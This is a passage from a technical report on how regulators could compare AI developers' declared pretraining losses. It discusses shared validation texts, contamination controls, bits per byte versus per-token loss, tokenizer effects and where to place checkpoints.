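They compared models that differed in one respect at a time to find out what moves the curve. Changing the training data moved it a long way, and even removing duplicates from the Pile produced a slightly different curve. Changing the tokenizer usually made little difference once they converted losses to bits per byte, although one group of downloaded models sat noticeably off the curve. Architecture also mattered little. Replacing Mamba with Llama, a transformer, changed the loss on test answers by no more than 0.16 for models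 of the size in the table above, whereas changing the data changed it by up to 0.87. Model size, context length and optimizer settings had almost no effect.

Two models with equal loss on a shared text should do about equally well on tests if they trained on the same data, but not necessarily otherwise. The two collections that none of the models trained on, RefinedWeb and SlimPajama, illustrate this. On RefinedWeb, the FineWeb-Edu and Pile models have nearly equal losses, 3.77 and 3.76, but very different test results. The FineWeb-Edu model does best on the tests by a wide margin, but it has the highest loss of the three on SlimPajama, so a regulator that had chosen SlimPajama as its neutral text would have ranked it last.

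Those rows are only a rough guide. The models are tiny by current standards. More than half of the gap in test loss between the FineWeb-Edu and Pile models comes from one test, MMLU, and the C4 model does best of the three on two other tests. Large developers also mix many sources, so their curves probably lie closer together than those of models trained on a single collection. But the official can't tell how close without knowing something about A's and B's data.

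### When the validation text reverses the ranking

Lourie and colleagues show that the choice of shared text can change the conclusion even when the models and their test scores stay the same. They took the models that Gadre and colleagues had trained on C4 and on RedPajama, and plotted test scores against loss on two texts, C4 and a collection of code in 100 programming languages. The tests were HellaSwag, which uses everyday scenes, and CoQA, which asks questions about a passage in the form of a conversation.

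| Test | Against loss on C4 | Against loss on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Both groups of models follow the same curve | C4 models look much better |
| CoQA | RedPajama models look better | C4 models look better |

The likely explanation is that C4 consists of filtered web pages, while RedPajama also includes technical material from sources such as arXiv and Stack Exchange. A model trained on C4 is therefore worse at predicting code than its general ability would suggest. To match a RedPajama model's loss on code, it needs more training or more parameters, which also raise its scores on questions about everyday scenes. At equal code loss, the C4 model is therefore the stronger general model.

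Measuring declared loss on a single text will favour developers whose training data resembles that text. If the text were all code, a model trained heavily on code would look more capable than it is on other tasks, and a model trained mostly on prose would look less capable. Reporting loss on several kinds of text makes this bias visible, because the official reading the declarations can see that one developer leads on code while another leads on prose.

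Loss is also harder to relate to task performance when the models being compared have similar losses. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, Lourie and colleagues found no trend among one research group's models, whose losses were fairly close together. The trend was clearer in Gadre and colleagues' models, which covered a wider range of losses. Frontier models may also have similar losses, so a relationship that looks strong across small and large models may not help much in ranking frontier models.

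### Contamination and the Paloma benchmark

Another weakness of a public text is that developers can train on it, deliberately or not. Even a small overlap can spoil a comparison. If a model with a loss of 1.9 on the shared text memorises 2% of it almost perfectly, its average loss falls by about 0.038, more than the 0.03 gap the official would be trying to interpret.

Paloma, a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI, was the most careful early attempt to control for this. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) divided about 124 million tokens from 16 sources into 546 domains, such as individual subreddits, academic fields and programming languages. They aimed for at least 100,000 tokens per domain and 1 million per source, after measuring how much results varied between samples of different sizes. They also trained six 1-billion-parameter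 models on different corpora as reference points.

Before training those models, they deleted every training document that contained a paragraph exactly matching one in Paloma. They ignored paragraphs of fewer than 13 tokens, since short strings often match by coincidence. They did not do this for code, because its lines are short and many programs repeat them.

This worked for researchers who controlled the whole training process, but it is a weak safeguard for declarations. Exact matching misses copies with small edits, and an outsider can't confirm that a developer ran the search. Honest developers also make mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that parts of BIG-bench accidentally got into GPT-4's training data. OpenAI discovered this only when it checked for contamination, and it left BIG-bench out of its reported results.

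A developer can also lower a model's loss on a public text without copying any of it, by training on more text of the same kind. In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' table, the model trained on C4 had by far the lowest loss on held-out C4 text and the highest loss on the test answers. If C4 were the official text, the developer of that model would look best without breaking any rule.

### Secret text

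GPT-4 was also an early example of a developer measuring loss on text it had kept private. OpenAI used a large body of code from its internal codebase that was not in the training set. To predict GPT-4's final loss on this code, it fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to the final losses of smaller models, which used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from that run, and it was very accurate.

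The GPT-4 Technical Report showed that loss on unseen text can follow a predictable curve over a huge range of compute. But outsiders could compare almost nothing with its results, because it measured loss on OpenAI's internal codebase, which nobody else had, and gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's undisclosed total. The text was also all code, probably in the style of a single company.

A secret text helps the reader of a declaration only if someone other than the developers holds it and applies it to all of them. Secrecy then prevents contamination for as long as it lasts. But outsiders can't inspect the text for errors or bias, and a developer that does badly can't tell whether the selection was fair. Each use also risks a leak, because either the text has to go to the developer or the model has to go to the holder.

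### Text written after training

A holder can avoid some of these problems by using text that didn't exist when the developer finished training. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, did this because most developers don't disclose their training data. They collected web pages and mathematics papers from September and October 2023 and code from June to September 2023, the newest material available when they ran their experiments.

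Recently dated text isn't always new, because programmers copy old code into new projects and news sites republish old articles. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, dealt with this when they built a test set from GitHub projects created between May and November 2024. They removed exact copies and near-duplicates, and checked that the code would compile. They also banned text that a language model had written or edited, because models from the same family would predict it unusually well. That rule gets harder to apply as programmers and writers use models for more of their work.

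Fresh text is biased toward models with more recent training data, because they can more easily predict its mentions of new people, products and events. If B's data ended a year after A's, B may have a lower loss on this month's news without being any better at reasoning or programming. A holder can limit this bias by including material that dates slowly, such as mathematics and fiction, and by asking each developer to declare when its training data ends.

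### Matching the text to the ability

Evidence so far suggests that loss on an arbitrary text is a poor guide to ability when models were trained on different data, but Huang and colleagues found that loss on a well-matched text can be a good one. They tested 31 public base models from many organisations, with different data, tokenizers and architectures. They measured how well each model predicted web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, and compared the results with its scores on benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics respectively.

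They described this as a test of compression. A program can use a model's predictions to store text in fewer bits, and the number of bits it needs is almost exactly the model's total loss in base 2. They divided that total by the number of characters to get bits per character. In each of the three areas, bits per character had a correlation of around −0.95 with the average test score. Across all areas together, the correlation was −0.93, and a straight line predicted average scores with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points.

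The correlation between loss and test scores was much weaker when Huang and colleagues measured loss on text unlike the test, such as web pages for mathematics tests or code for knowledge tests. For MMLU, the correlation was −0.890 with web pages and −0.930 with textbooks, which are more like MMLU's exam questions. For a version of the school mathematics test GSM8K in which models write short programs to find the answers, a mixture of code and mathematics papers gave a stronger correlation than either alone.

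This fits with Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results better than it first appears. Huang and colleagues' models ranged from 1.3 billion to 72 billion parameters, and differences in ability across that range can easily be larger than the differences between curves. The typical error of 3.1 points is also for a single model, and if the errors are independent, the error in the difference between two models is about 4.4 points. So the official could use loss to tell a strong model from a mediocre one, but not to rank two models that differ by a couple of points.

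The strong correlation Huang and colleagues found for mathematics also depended on leaving out three Qwen models, whose scores were higher than their loss suggested. They had good reason to exclude these models, which appeared to have trained on some of the mathematics questions. To check for this, they examined the 20% of tokens in each question to which a model gave the lowest probability. If even these tokens have fairly high probabilities, the model has probably seen the question before. The result supports declaring loss, because comparing test scores with loss on fresh text made the models with inflated scores stand out.

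Xuyang and colleagues dispute the straight line. Using Huang and colleagues' method on newer code models, they found no clear correlation at all. They then used a wider set of tests covering several programming languages and four kinds of task, and gave each model a short round of training on the required answer format. After these changes, the logarithm of the score fell in a straight line as bits per character rose, with a correlation of −0.956:

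$$\ln S \approx a - b \cdot \mathrm{BPC}$$

S is the overall score, BPC is bits per character, and a and b are constants. On this curve, equal falls in BPC multiply the score by the same factor, so the same improvement in loss adds more points for a strong model than for a weak one. Gadre and colleagues' equation for average error has the same exponential shape.

Xuyang and colleagues report a typical error of 0.057 for this curve and 0.115 for a straight line. The two errors may not be directly comparable, because the first seems to be in logarithms of the score and the second in the score itself. Xuyang and colleagues also changed the models, the tests and the preparation of the models together, so it is hard to know which change explains the difference from the earlier result. Their correlation was weaker for single tasks, and weaker for SQL, a database language, than for Python. Both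 papers support using loss on code as a guide to average coding ability, but neither gives a formula that the official could safely use to turn a declared loss into a score.

Loss on a chosen text may not predict some abilities. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) reports that neither pretraining loss nor loss on long texts correlated with how well models handled long inputs. Huang and colleagues restricted their claim to short and medium inputs and gave every model the same window of 1,900 tokens. A declared loss therefore gives little assurance that a model can work through a long document.

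### Languages and domain weights

Paloma covers only English and code, and Huang and colleagues' texts are mostly English and code too. Loss on these texts could badly misrepresent a developer that serves a market in another language. In Yandex's own tests, its model scored 67.9% on difficult factual questions in Russian, against 65.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, a larger Chinese model. On TriviaQA, which is in English, Yandex's model scored 79.0% and DeepSeek's scored 89.4%. These are test scores, not losses, but loss on an English-only text would probably miss the same strength in Russian.

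Losses from different languages and domains can be combined in more than one way. Averaging over all tokens gives the most weight to the domain with the most text. In Paloma, academic papers from one source make up 27% of the tokens, so they would dominate the average only because that source had many subcategories. Giving each domain equal weight avoids this but lets one unusual domain distort the result, particularly if the average is of perplexities.

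Magnusson and colleagues trained a model on C4 that had a perplexity of 391,171 on RedPajama's arXiv papers, but only 14 on a similar collection of academic papers in Dolma, another corpus. RedPajama's version contains a lot of LaTeX, the typesetting code that scientists use, which C4's filters had probably removed from the training data. The high perplexity therefore reflects formatting more than knowledge of science. RedPajama has seven domains in Paloma, so this one alone would push their equal-weight average perplexity above 55,000. A perplexity of 391,171 corresponds to a loss of 12.9. If the other six domains each had a loss of 2.64 (a perplexity of 14), the average loss would be 4.1, which is high but plausible.

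Averages also hide differences within a domain. When Magnusson and colleagues broke down one model's loss by token, about 5% of the vocabulary accounted for roughly half of the total, because common words appear so often. A model could therefore get noticeably better at predicting rare technical terms while its average loss barely changed. Magnusson and colleagues also found that lower loss on some of Paloma's sources was correlated with better results on certain tests and worse results on others. A single weighted average would hide this, so developers should report every domain separately.

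### A specification for a shared set

A workable shared set would contain fresh text from several matched domains and be held by an independent party. The numbers below are a starting point, and a regulator should test them on public models before making them binding.

| Feature | Proposed rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 10 million characters per domain | In Huang and colleagues' test on web text, the correlation stopped improving at about 3 million |
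| Domains | General web pages, reference works, fiction, conversation, mathematics papers, science papers, Python, other programming languages | Loss predicts ability best when the text resembles the task |
| Languages | At least five besides English, each as its own domain | English results may not carry over |
| Date | Written after the declarer's training data ends | Developers can't have trained on it |
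| Cleaning | Near-duplicates of older text and model-written text removed, using fixed rules | Copies and familiar styles lower loss artificially |
| Model | Base model, before post-training | Fine-tuned models no longer predict ordinary text well |
| Method | Same context window and same treatment of long documents for everyone | More context lowers loss |
| Reporting | One loss per domain, plus an equal-weight average of the losses | Readers can see where the models differ |

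Measuring loss on a set of this size takes little compute. Thirteen domains come to 130 million characters, or very roughly 33 million tokens. Xuyang and colleagues process text in overlapping windows, so most tokens pass through the model about four times. For Developer A's 400-billion-parameter model, that takes around 10^20 operations, about three millionths of its training compute. Collecting and cleaning the text will cost much more than the computation.

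The domains in the table match the abilities that researchers have already tested. A regulator worried about biological weapons might want to add biology papers, but should first use existing models to check that loss on those papers predicts scores on relevant tests.

The hardest part is renewing the text, which the holder needs to do regularly, perhaps every six months, or newer models will have trained on it. A new edition has a different entropy, so a reader can't directly compare A's loss on one edition with B's loss on the next. The holder can correct for this by keeping a panel of open models that finished training before either edition's text was written, and measuring their loss on both. If the panel averages 0.620 bits per byte on the old edition and 0.632 on the new one, the reader subtracts 0.012 from losses on the new edition. The reader can judge how far to trust this correction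 by how much the shift varies across the panel. If it ranges from 0.008 to 0.016, a gap of 0.005 between A and B is weak evidence of a real difference.

The holder of the text should be independent of all the developers. A national AI institute could hold it under domestic law, and a body that the parties run jointly could hold it under a treaty. Before receiving the text, the developer would file a cryptographic fingerprint of its finished base model, which would reveal any later change to the weights. The holder should publish each edition of the text upon retiring it, so that outsiders can check the selection and repeat the measurements on open models.

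The holder should also permanently withhold a random tenth of every domain from developers. If a developer obtained the rest early and trained on it, its model would have a clearly lower loss on the released text than on the withheld text. The comparison requires access to the model, so the holder would probably save it for declarations that look suspicious, such as one with an unusually low loss and ordinary test scores.

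## Comparing loss between models with different tokenizers

Even on a shared text, two developers can't compare losses per token if their tokenizers differ. With longer tokens, a model makes fewer predictions, but each one covers more text and is usually harder. Bits per byte avoids this problem by dividing the total loss, in bits, by the length of the text in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

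### From loss per token to bits per byte

Suppose a text is n bytes long and a tokenizer divides it into T tokens. If the model's average loss is L nats per token (the nat is the unit for natural logarithms), its total loss is TL nats. One bit is ln 2 nats, or about 0.693, so the loss in bits per byte is:

$$\mathrm{BPB} = \frac{TL}{n\ln 2} = \frac{T}{n}\times\frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

T/n is the number of tokens per byte, and L/ln 2 is the loss in bits per token.

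Changing the unit can reverse the order of two models. Suppose Developer A's tokens average 4.5 bytes and Developer B's average 5.0, and both measure loss on a text of 9 million bytes:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in nats per token | 1.90 | 2.05 |
| Loss in bits per token | 2.741 | 2.958 |
| Tokens in the text | 2.0 million | 1.8 million |
| Total loss | 5.48 million bits | 5.32 million bits |
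| Loss in bits per byte | 0.609 | 0.592 |

A's model has the lower loss per token, but B's model predicts the text better. A compression program would need about 159,000 fewer bits to store the text with B's model than with A's.

Subtracting one of these figures from the other still cancels the entropy of the shared text. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *Byte Language Models* that tokenizing a text doesn't change its total entropy if the tokenizer can restore the original exactly.

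Bits per byte is harder to compare between languages because UTF-8, the standard encoding, uses one byte for an English letter, two for a Russian one and three for most Chinese characters. A model can therefore have fewer bits per byte in Russian than in English without being better at Russian. This doesn't matter when the official compares A and B on the same Russian text, but it would distort a comparison of A's Russian and English figures. For comparisons between languages, *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also reports bits per sentence, measured on translations of the same sentences.

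### Settings that change the figure

Two people can measure the same model on the same text and get different results, partly because they cut long documents into windows differently. The software has to cut them because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. If the windows don't overlap, the model must predict the start of each one with almost no preceding text. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) warns that using non-overlapping windows favours models with longer windows. Giving every model the same token limit isn't quite fair either, since 2,000 tokens would hold 9,000 bytes of text for A and 10,000 for B.

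If the software stops measuring loss partway through a document, it must count only the bytes up to that point. Suppose it measures loss on the first 8,000 bytes of a 10,000-byte document and gets 4,800 bits. The correct figure is 0.60 bits per byte, but dividing by the whole document's length would give 0.48.

A faulty tokenizer can also lower a model's loss in bits per byte. For *TokEval*, Meister (2026) trained small models that differed only in their tokenizers. Three of the tokenizers had no tokens for 32 of the 256 possible byte values and silently deleted those bytes, so their models never had to predict them. One of these models had a loss of 0.371 bits per byte on computer code. When Meister repaired its tokenizer and trained a new model, the loss was 0.399, so the fault had made the first model look about 7% better.

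A declaration's rules should therefore fix at least these settings:

| Setting | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
| Byte count | Count the bytes of the original UTF-8 file, before any tokenizer changes it |
| Unicode normalization | Distribute the text in one standard form, because "é" can take two bytes or three |
| Lost characters | Turn the tokens back into text, compare it with the original and report any difference |
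| Context length | Same limit in bytes for everyone, with overlapping windows and a minimum amount of preceding text |
| Documents | Measure each one separately, and count only the bytes on which the model was scored |
| Special tokens | Put the model's usual start marker before each document without counting its loss; leave out the end marker, which adds loss but no bytes |
| Division into tokens | Use the tokenizer's standard division, since others are often possible |
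| Averaging | Divide total bits by total bytes within each domain, so that short documents don't get extra weight |

### Untrained models do not tie

Even with these settings fixed, the tokenizer affects the result. Meister, like many researchers, calls bits per byte "tokenizer-agnostic". Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) dispute this in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, starting with models that have learned nothing.

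An untrained model gives roughly the same probability to every token in its vocabulary, the set of tokens that its tokenizer can use. With V tokens to choose from, each prediction costs log₂ V bits, so the loss is:

$$\mathrm{BPB}_{\text{untrained}} = \frac{T}{n}\times\log_2 V$$

A larger vocabulary makes each prediction harder but allows longer tokens, so there are fewer predictions. The two effects don't cancel. Schaeffer and Koyejo measured this on English web text with byte pair encoding (BPE), a common method that starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token:

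| Vocabulary | Bits per token | Tokens per byte | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 8.00 | 1.0000 | 8.000 |
| 24,114 | 14.56 | 0.2225 | 3.239 |
| 1,048,576 | 20.00 | 0.1966 | 3.932 |

The middle row has the lowest loss. An untrained model with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens therefore has a loss 0.69 bits per byte lower than an untrained model with a vocabulary of a million. The best vocabulary size depends on the text. It was 8,271 for code, 504 for Hindi and 117,360 for Russian, while Chinese had no clear minimum up to a million.

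How the tokenizer is built also matters. SuperBPE, a variant of BPE, allows one token to span several words. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared two published tokenizers with vocabularies of 200,000 tokens, one built with BPE and the other with SuperBPE, and the untrained models using them differed in loss by 0.88 bits per byte.

These differences arise because the developer builds the tokenizer from real text. Common words become single tokens, so even a random choice among tokens produces "the" far more often than "xqz". If a tokenizer instead cut text into blocks of equal length, without learning from data, an untrained model would score exactly 8 bits per byte whatever the block length.

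The result shows that bits per byte measures the tokenizer and the model together. The differences are much smaller between the trained models that Meister compares, and nobody will declare an untrained model. Measuring the two together would be harmless for a declaration if tokenizers that lowered loss also made models more capable.

### Lower loss without better scores

Schaeffer and Koyejo tested this with models that Meister had released. The models all had 24 layers and saw the same documents in the same order, but they used 85 different tokenizers. Larger vocabularies added parameters, so the models ranged from 0.98 to 1.60 billion parameters. The documents came to between 9.0 and 10.5 billion tokens, depending on the tokenizer.

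For each model, they measured bits per byte on the text of four tests, including the reference answers, and compared it with the model's scores. BLiMP checks whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. MBPP and HumanEval consist of short programming problems, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. If lower loss meant better performance, bits per byte and scores would have a strong negative correlation.

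| Test | Correlation between loss and score | Strongest correlation that noise would allow |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | +0.02 | 0.90 |
| MBPP | −0.22 | 0.51 |
| HumanEval | −0.28 | 0.77 |
| GSM8K | −0.30 | 0.66 |

The last column ignores the sign and accounts for how much a model's score changes when Meister retrains it with the same tokenizer. This noise partly explains why the correlations are weak, especially for MBPP, but every correlation is less than half as strong as it could have been given that noise. *Objective vs. Search* (Yavuz, Meister and Pimentel, 2026) found a similar mismatch. Tokenizers built by merging small units gave lower bits per byte in most of its experiments than tokenizers built by pruning a large vocabulary, but neither type was consistently better on BLiMP.

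Tomasz Limisiewicz, who also studies tokenization, objected that researchers should measure loss on held-out text from the training mixture instead of on the tests. Schaeffer and Koyejo checked this too, and found that loss on the held-out mixture had a rank correlation of −0.65 with GSM8K scores, compared with −0.22 for loss on the GSM8K text itself. They reply that the held-out loss must reflect something other than how well the model predicts mathematics problems, since the mixture is mostly web text.

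For a declaration, though, Limisiewicz has a point. The official wants a figure that predicts ability, whatever the reason, and noise in the GSM8K scores alone would limit any correlation to about 0.7. But the relationship changes with the text. On multilingual text, tokenizers with *higher* loss tended to have better MBPP scores, with a rank correlation of +0.36. Loss on the held-out mixture was also a poor guide to small differences. When two tokenizers' GSM8K scores differed by less than the typical variation between repeated runs, the one with lower loss scored higher in only 61% of pairs.

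### The parts of an answer's loss

Schaeffer and Koyejo explain the weak correlations by dividing a model's loss on a correct answer into three parts. Let x be the question, y the exact text of the correct answer, c the correct option and F the event that the model gives any of the listed options. Then:

$$-\log_2 p(y\mid x) = \underbrace{-\log_2 P(F\mid x)}_{\text{format}}\;\underbrace{-\log_2 P(c\mid F,x)}_{\text{decision}}\;\underbrace{-\log_2 p(y\mid c,F,x)}_{\text{rendering}}$$

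The format term is the part of the loss for giving one of the options at all, the decision term is the part for choosing the correct one, and the rendering term is the part for expressing that choice in the exact words of the reference answer. The rendering term is zero when each option has only one accepted wording, but generally not for programming problems, because many different programs can solve the same problem.

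Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.006 and the three wrong options 0.002, 0.001 and 0.001. These add up to 0.01, so the format term is 6.64 bits. The correct option has 60% of that total, so the decision term is 0.74 bits. If another tokenizer doubled all four probabilities, the format term would fall by one bit, and so would the loss on the correct answer. The model would still make the same choice, because its choice depends only on how the options' probabilities compare with each other, so multiple-choice accuracy wouldn't change.

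To see which part of the loss changes in practice, Schaeffer and Koyejo examined 49 trained models from Meister's collection and TokSuite, a set of models that use 14 existing tokenizers. They scored each model on four multiple-choice tests, once on the letter of the answer and once on its full text, giving 16 comparisons across the two collections. When a change of tokenizer raised loss on the correct answer by one bit, the decision term rose by an average of less than 0.2 bits in most comparisons and at most 0.46 bits in any, so most of the increase was in the format term. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, accuracy across Meister's tokenizers had a rank correlation of −0.89 with the decision term but only −0.37 with the whole loss.

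This explanation is convincing for small models, but it may apply less to A's and B's. All 49 models did no better than chance when they had to answer with a letter, so their decision terms had little room to improve. Schaeffer and Koyejo suggest that lower loss and better choices go together once a model's predictions are close to the true probabilities of the text. A frontier model's predictions should be much closer than those of a model with about a billion parameters. Its tokenizer might therefore weaken the link between loss and ability less, though we can't tell how much less from these experiments.

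### Unigram-normalized loss

Some researchers have tried to remove the tokenizer's influence by comparing each model with a unigram model, which ignores the preceding text and gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency. Unigram-normalized loss is the language model's loss per token minus the unigram model's. Lower is better, and a good model has a large negative value. Tao and colleagues used it in 2024 to find the best vocabulary size for a model, and described it as insensitive to vocabulary.

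Schaeffer and Koyejo show that it still depends on the tokenizer, because it can be rewritten as:

$$\mathcal{L}_u = \frac{n}{T}\times\left(\mathrm{BPB}_{\text{model}}-\mathrm{BPB}_{\text{unigram}}\right)$$

The formula again includes the number of bytes per token, n/T, and the unigram model's loss also depends on the tokenizer. For example, suppose unigram models have losses of 10.0 bits per token with A's tokenizer and 10.1 with B's. A's normalized loss is then 2.74 − 10.0 = −7.26, and B's is 2.96 − 10.1 = −7.14. A again has the lower normalized loss, although neither model's predictions have changed.

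Tao and colleagues had supported normalized loss by citing its correlation of 0.989 with bits per character. But their models varied greatly in size, and larger models do better on both measures. When Schaeffer and Koyejo removed the average difference between sizes, the correlation fell to 0.057. The two measures also led to different choices of vocabulary size. Bits per character was lowest at 96,256, the largest vocabulary Tao and colleagues tried, for every model size. Normalized loss was lowest somewhere between 10,240 and 48,128.

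Tao and colleagues also reported that a model with their predicted best vocabulary size, 35,000, scored 0.6 points higher on average than one with 32,000. This is weak support because they trained only one model with each vocabulary, and their formula predicts almost no difference between the two.

### Why no measure removes the tokenizer

The search for a perfectly neutral measure can't succeed. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no measure can meet all the conditions in this table if two tokenizers can both restore text exactly and their untrained models make different predictions:

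| Condition | Loss per token | Bits per byte | Unigram-normalized loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a given tokenizer, only the true probabilities get the best expected score | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Models that make the same predictions get the same score | No | Yes | No |
| Models that have learned nothing tie | No | No | Only if these are unigram models |

Two untrained models, one for each tokenizer, don't tie on text generated from the first model's probabilities. The first model's predictions are exactly right for this text. We can build a third model that uses the first tokenizer but copies the second model's predictions. This copy must score worse than the first model, because only the true probabilities get the best score. It must also score the same as the second model, because equal predictions get equal scores. The second model therefore scores worse than the first.

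For declarations, the best condition to give up is that untrained models score the same. If equal predictions could get different scores, a developer could improve its figure without improving its model. For example, developer A could use an existing method to convert its model's token probabilities into exact probabilities for single bytes, then report 0.42 nats per byte instead of 1.90 nats per token. If the rules asked only for loss per prediction, A would appear far ahead of B, though A's bits per byte would still be 0.609. Bits per byte is therefore the right unit to require, even though it depends on the tokenizer.

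### Why tokenizers barely moved the loss curves

Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied a different question and found that changing the tokenizer barely shifted the curves relating loss on one text to loss on another, so their finding need not conflict with these results, though it seems to.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues asked whether models with different tokenizers fall on the same curve. A tokenizer that lowers loss on both web text and test answers moves a model along that curve without shifting the curve itself. They measured test performance by loss on the correct answers, which includes the format term, rather than by accuracy. A tokenizer could therefore lower both losses without helping the model choose correctly.

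Their checkpoints also covered a wide range of losses, and the tokenizer's effect is small compared with that range. Schaeffer and Koyejo removed most other differences, so little remained besides the tokenizer's effect and noise. A and B have equal compute and similar losses, so the tokenizer's effect is harder to dismiss when comparing them.

### How large the tokenizer effect is

The differences that matter to the official are small in bits per byte. Here are several from earlier sections, converted at 4.5 bytes per token, beside two from Meister's models:

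| Difference | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Too small to separate two models (0.01 nats per token) | 0.003 |
| Gap that would point to different recipes (0.03 nats per token) | 0.010 |
| Best and worst ways of dividing a compute budget on the refitted Chinchilla curve | 0.018 |
| A and B in the example above | 0.018 |
| Two of Meister's tokenizers, on the same held-out text | 0.024 |
| Tokenizer that deleted bytes, before and after repair | 0.028 |

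The 0.024 gap is between 0.749, the second-highest held-out loss in Meister's collection, and 0.7255, which is also fairly high for a BPE tokenizer. Replacing 0.7255 with the loss from one of the best tokenizers would widen the gap. Some of the gap may come from differences in vocabulary size, and so in the number of parameters. But Meister also compared tokenizers with vocabularies of about 128,000 on sentences in 215 languages. Losses were between 2.618 and 2.657 bits per byte for models with BPE tokenizers, and between 2.666 and 2.687 for those with UnigramLM, a method that prunes a large vocabulary. The highest of these losses is 2.6% above the lowest. B's advantage over A is 2.9%, so the choice of tokenizer could plausibly account for nearly all of it.

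The effect could be larger if one developer trained its model to predict single bytes without a tokenizer. Such a model makes several predictions where an ordinary model makes one, so each byte of text requires more computation. Wang and colleagues found that byte models had lower loss than ordinary models with the same number of parameters, but higher loss for the same training compute. A byte model could therefore look worse than an ordinary model with the same declared compute, yet be better at some tasks. In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on about the same text. The byte model scored 99.6% on a test of manipulating words and letters, while the ordinary model scored 76.4%, though the byte model had used more computation.

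### What to declare about the tokenizer

Developers should declare tokens per byte, vocabulary size and total loss for each domain, because this takes almost no effort and lets the reader recalculate bits per byte. An unusual number of tokens per byte can also be a sign that a tokenizer handles a language badly or has lost some of the text.

However, these figures don't let the reader correct for the tokenizer. Measuring each model's improvement over an untrained model mostly penalises B for having a tokenizer that starts closer to real text. Suppose A has a vocabulary of 128,000 and B has 200,000. Untrained models would start at 3.77 bits per byte with A's tokenizer and 3.52 with B's, so A has improved by 3.16 and B by only 2.93. That puts A ahead by 0.23, about 13 times B's original lead, even though A's model still predicts the text less well.

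The reader also can't reliably predict ability directly from any single property of the tokenizer (*No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, 2026). On one English analogy test, 13 of the 14 TokSuite models scored between 70% and 82%. The other, which used the tokenizer of BERT, an older model, scored 36%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

A better option is for the holder of the shared text to measure the effect. Each developer would give the holder its tokenizer, and the holder would train a small model with each one on the same documents, repeating the runs to estimate noise. If B's tokenizer alone lowered loss by 0.015 bits per byte, B's lead of 0.018 would be weak evidence that the rest of its recipe was better than A's. Training a model like Meister's, with 1.27 billion parameters and 9.2 billion training tokens, takes about 7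 × 10^19 FLOP, around two millionths of the compute that A or B declared.

This method is limited because the effect may change as models grow. Meister trained five of the models on a further 10 billion tokens and their order by loss stayed the same, but A trained on more than a thousand times as much text. The holder could use the small models to judge whether the tokenizers might explain a gap, but shouldn't subtract the result as an exact correction. Without such a test, an official should treat a gap of less than about 3% between developers with different tokenizers as unresolved.

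## Measuring a model at intermediate checkpoints

A final loss shows how good a model was when training ended, but not how fast it was still improving. Suppose Developers A and B declare the same final loss, but A's loss fell by 0.009 over the last doubling of compute and B's by 0.001. Longer training alone would probably improve A's model but not B's. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) found a similar levelling off when they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data. Its average accuracy on standard tests rose from about 46% to 52% between 20 billion and 80 billion tokens, but by less than one percentage point between 80 billion and 160 billion.

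Readers can also check the final figure against earlier measurements. If the final loss is well below the trend, the developer may have changed the training data, trained on the test text or made a mistake. This check requires comparable measurements, but a checkpoint from the middle of a run often isn't comparable with a finished model.

### Where to place the checkpoints

A declaration's rules could place reference checkpoints by tokens seen, compute spent, fraction of the run completed or loss reached. The choice matters when models differ in size, as A's and B's do:

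| Rule | Developer A's checkpoint | Developer B's checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, 33% of the run | 6 × 10^24 FLOP, 17% of the run |
| After 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 trillion tokens, 33% of the run | 10 trillion tokens, 33% of the run |
| After a third of the run | 5 trillion tokens, 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 10 trillion tokens, 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| At a loss of 1.92 | 2.8 trillion tokens, 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 5.3 trillion tokens, 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

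The last row comes from the refitted Chinchilla curve. That curve describes finished models, so real checkpoints would reach the same loss somewhat later.

Tokens are easy to count, but when A and B have each processed 5 trillion, A has used twice as much compute as B. Their tokens may also differ in length.

A checkpoint set at a fraction of the training run has no fixed position until the developer has settled the run's length. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI changed the planned length for both of its Olmo 3 base models. It started the 7-billion-parameter model on a schedule for 5 trillion tokens and later stretched the second half to reach 5.93 trillion, which would have moved a halfway checkpoint from 2.5 trillion tokens to almost 3 trillion. It planned 5.93 trillion tokens for the 32-billion-parameter model and stopped at 5.5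 trillion.

If checkpoints were set by loss, a regulator could ask for tests near the loss at which an ability tends to appear, such as 2.2 in Du and colleagues' experiments. But the developer would have to measure loss constantly to find that point, and the loss could cross it several times because of random fluctuations.

Compute is the best default for placing checkpoints, because legal thresholds already use it and a checkpoint fixed in FLOP doesn't move if the developer extends the run. Each further improvement in loss takes more compute than the last, so the checkpoints should be a constant factor apart. For example, checkpoints at 4.5 × 10^24, 9 × 10^24 and 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP would fall an eighth, a quarter and half of the way through A's and B's runs.

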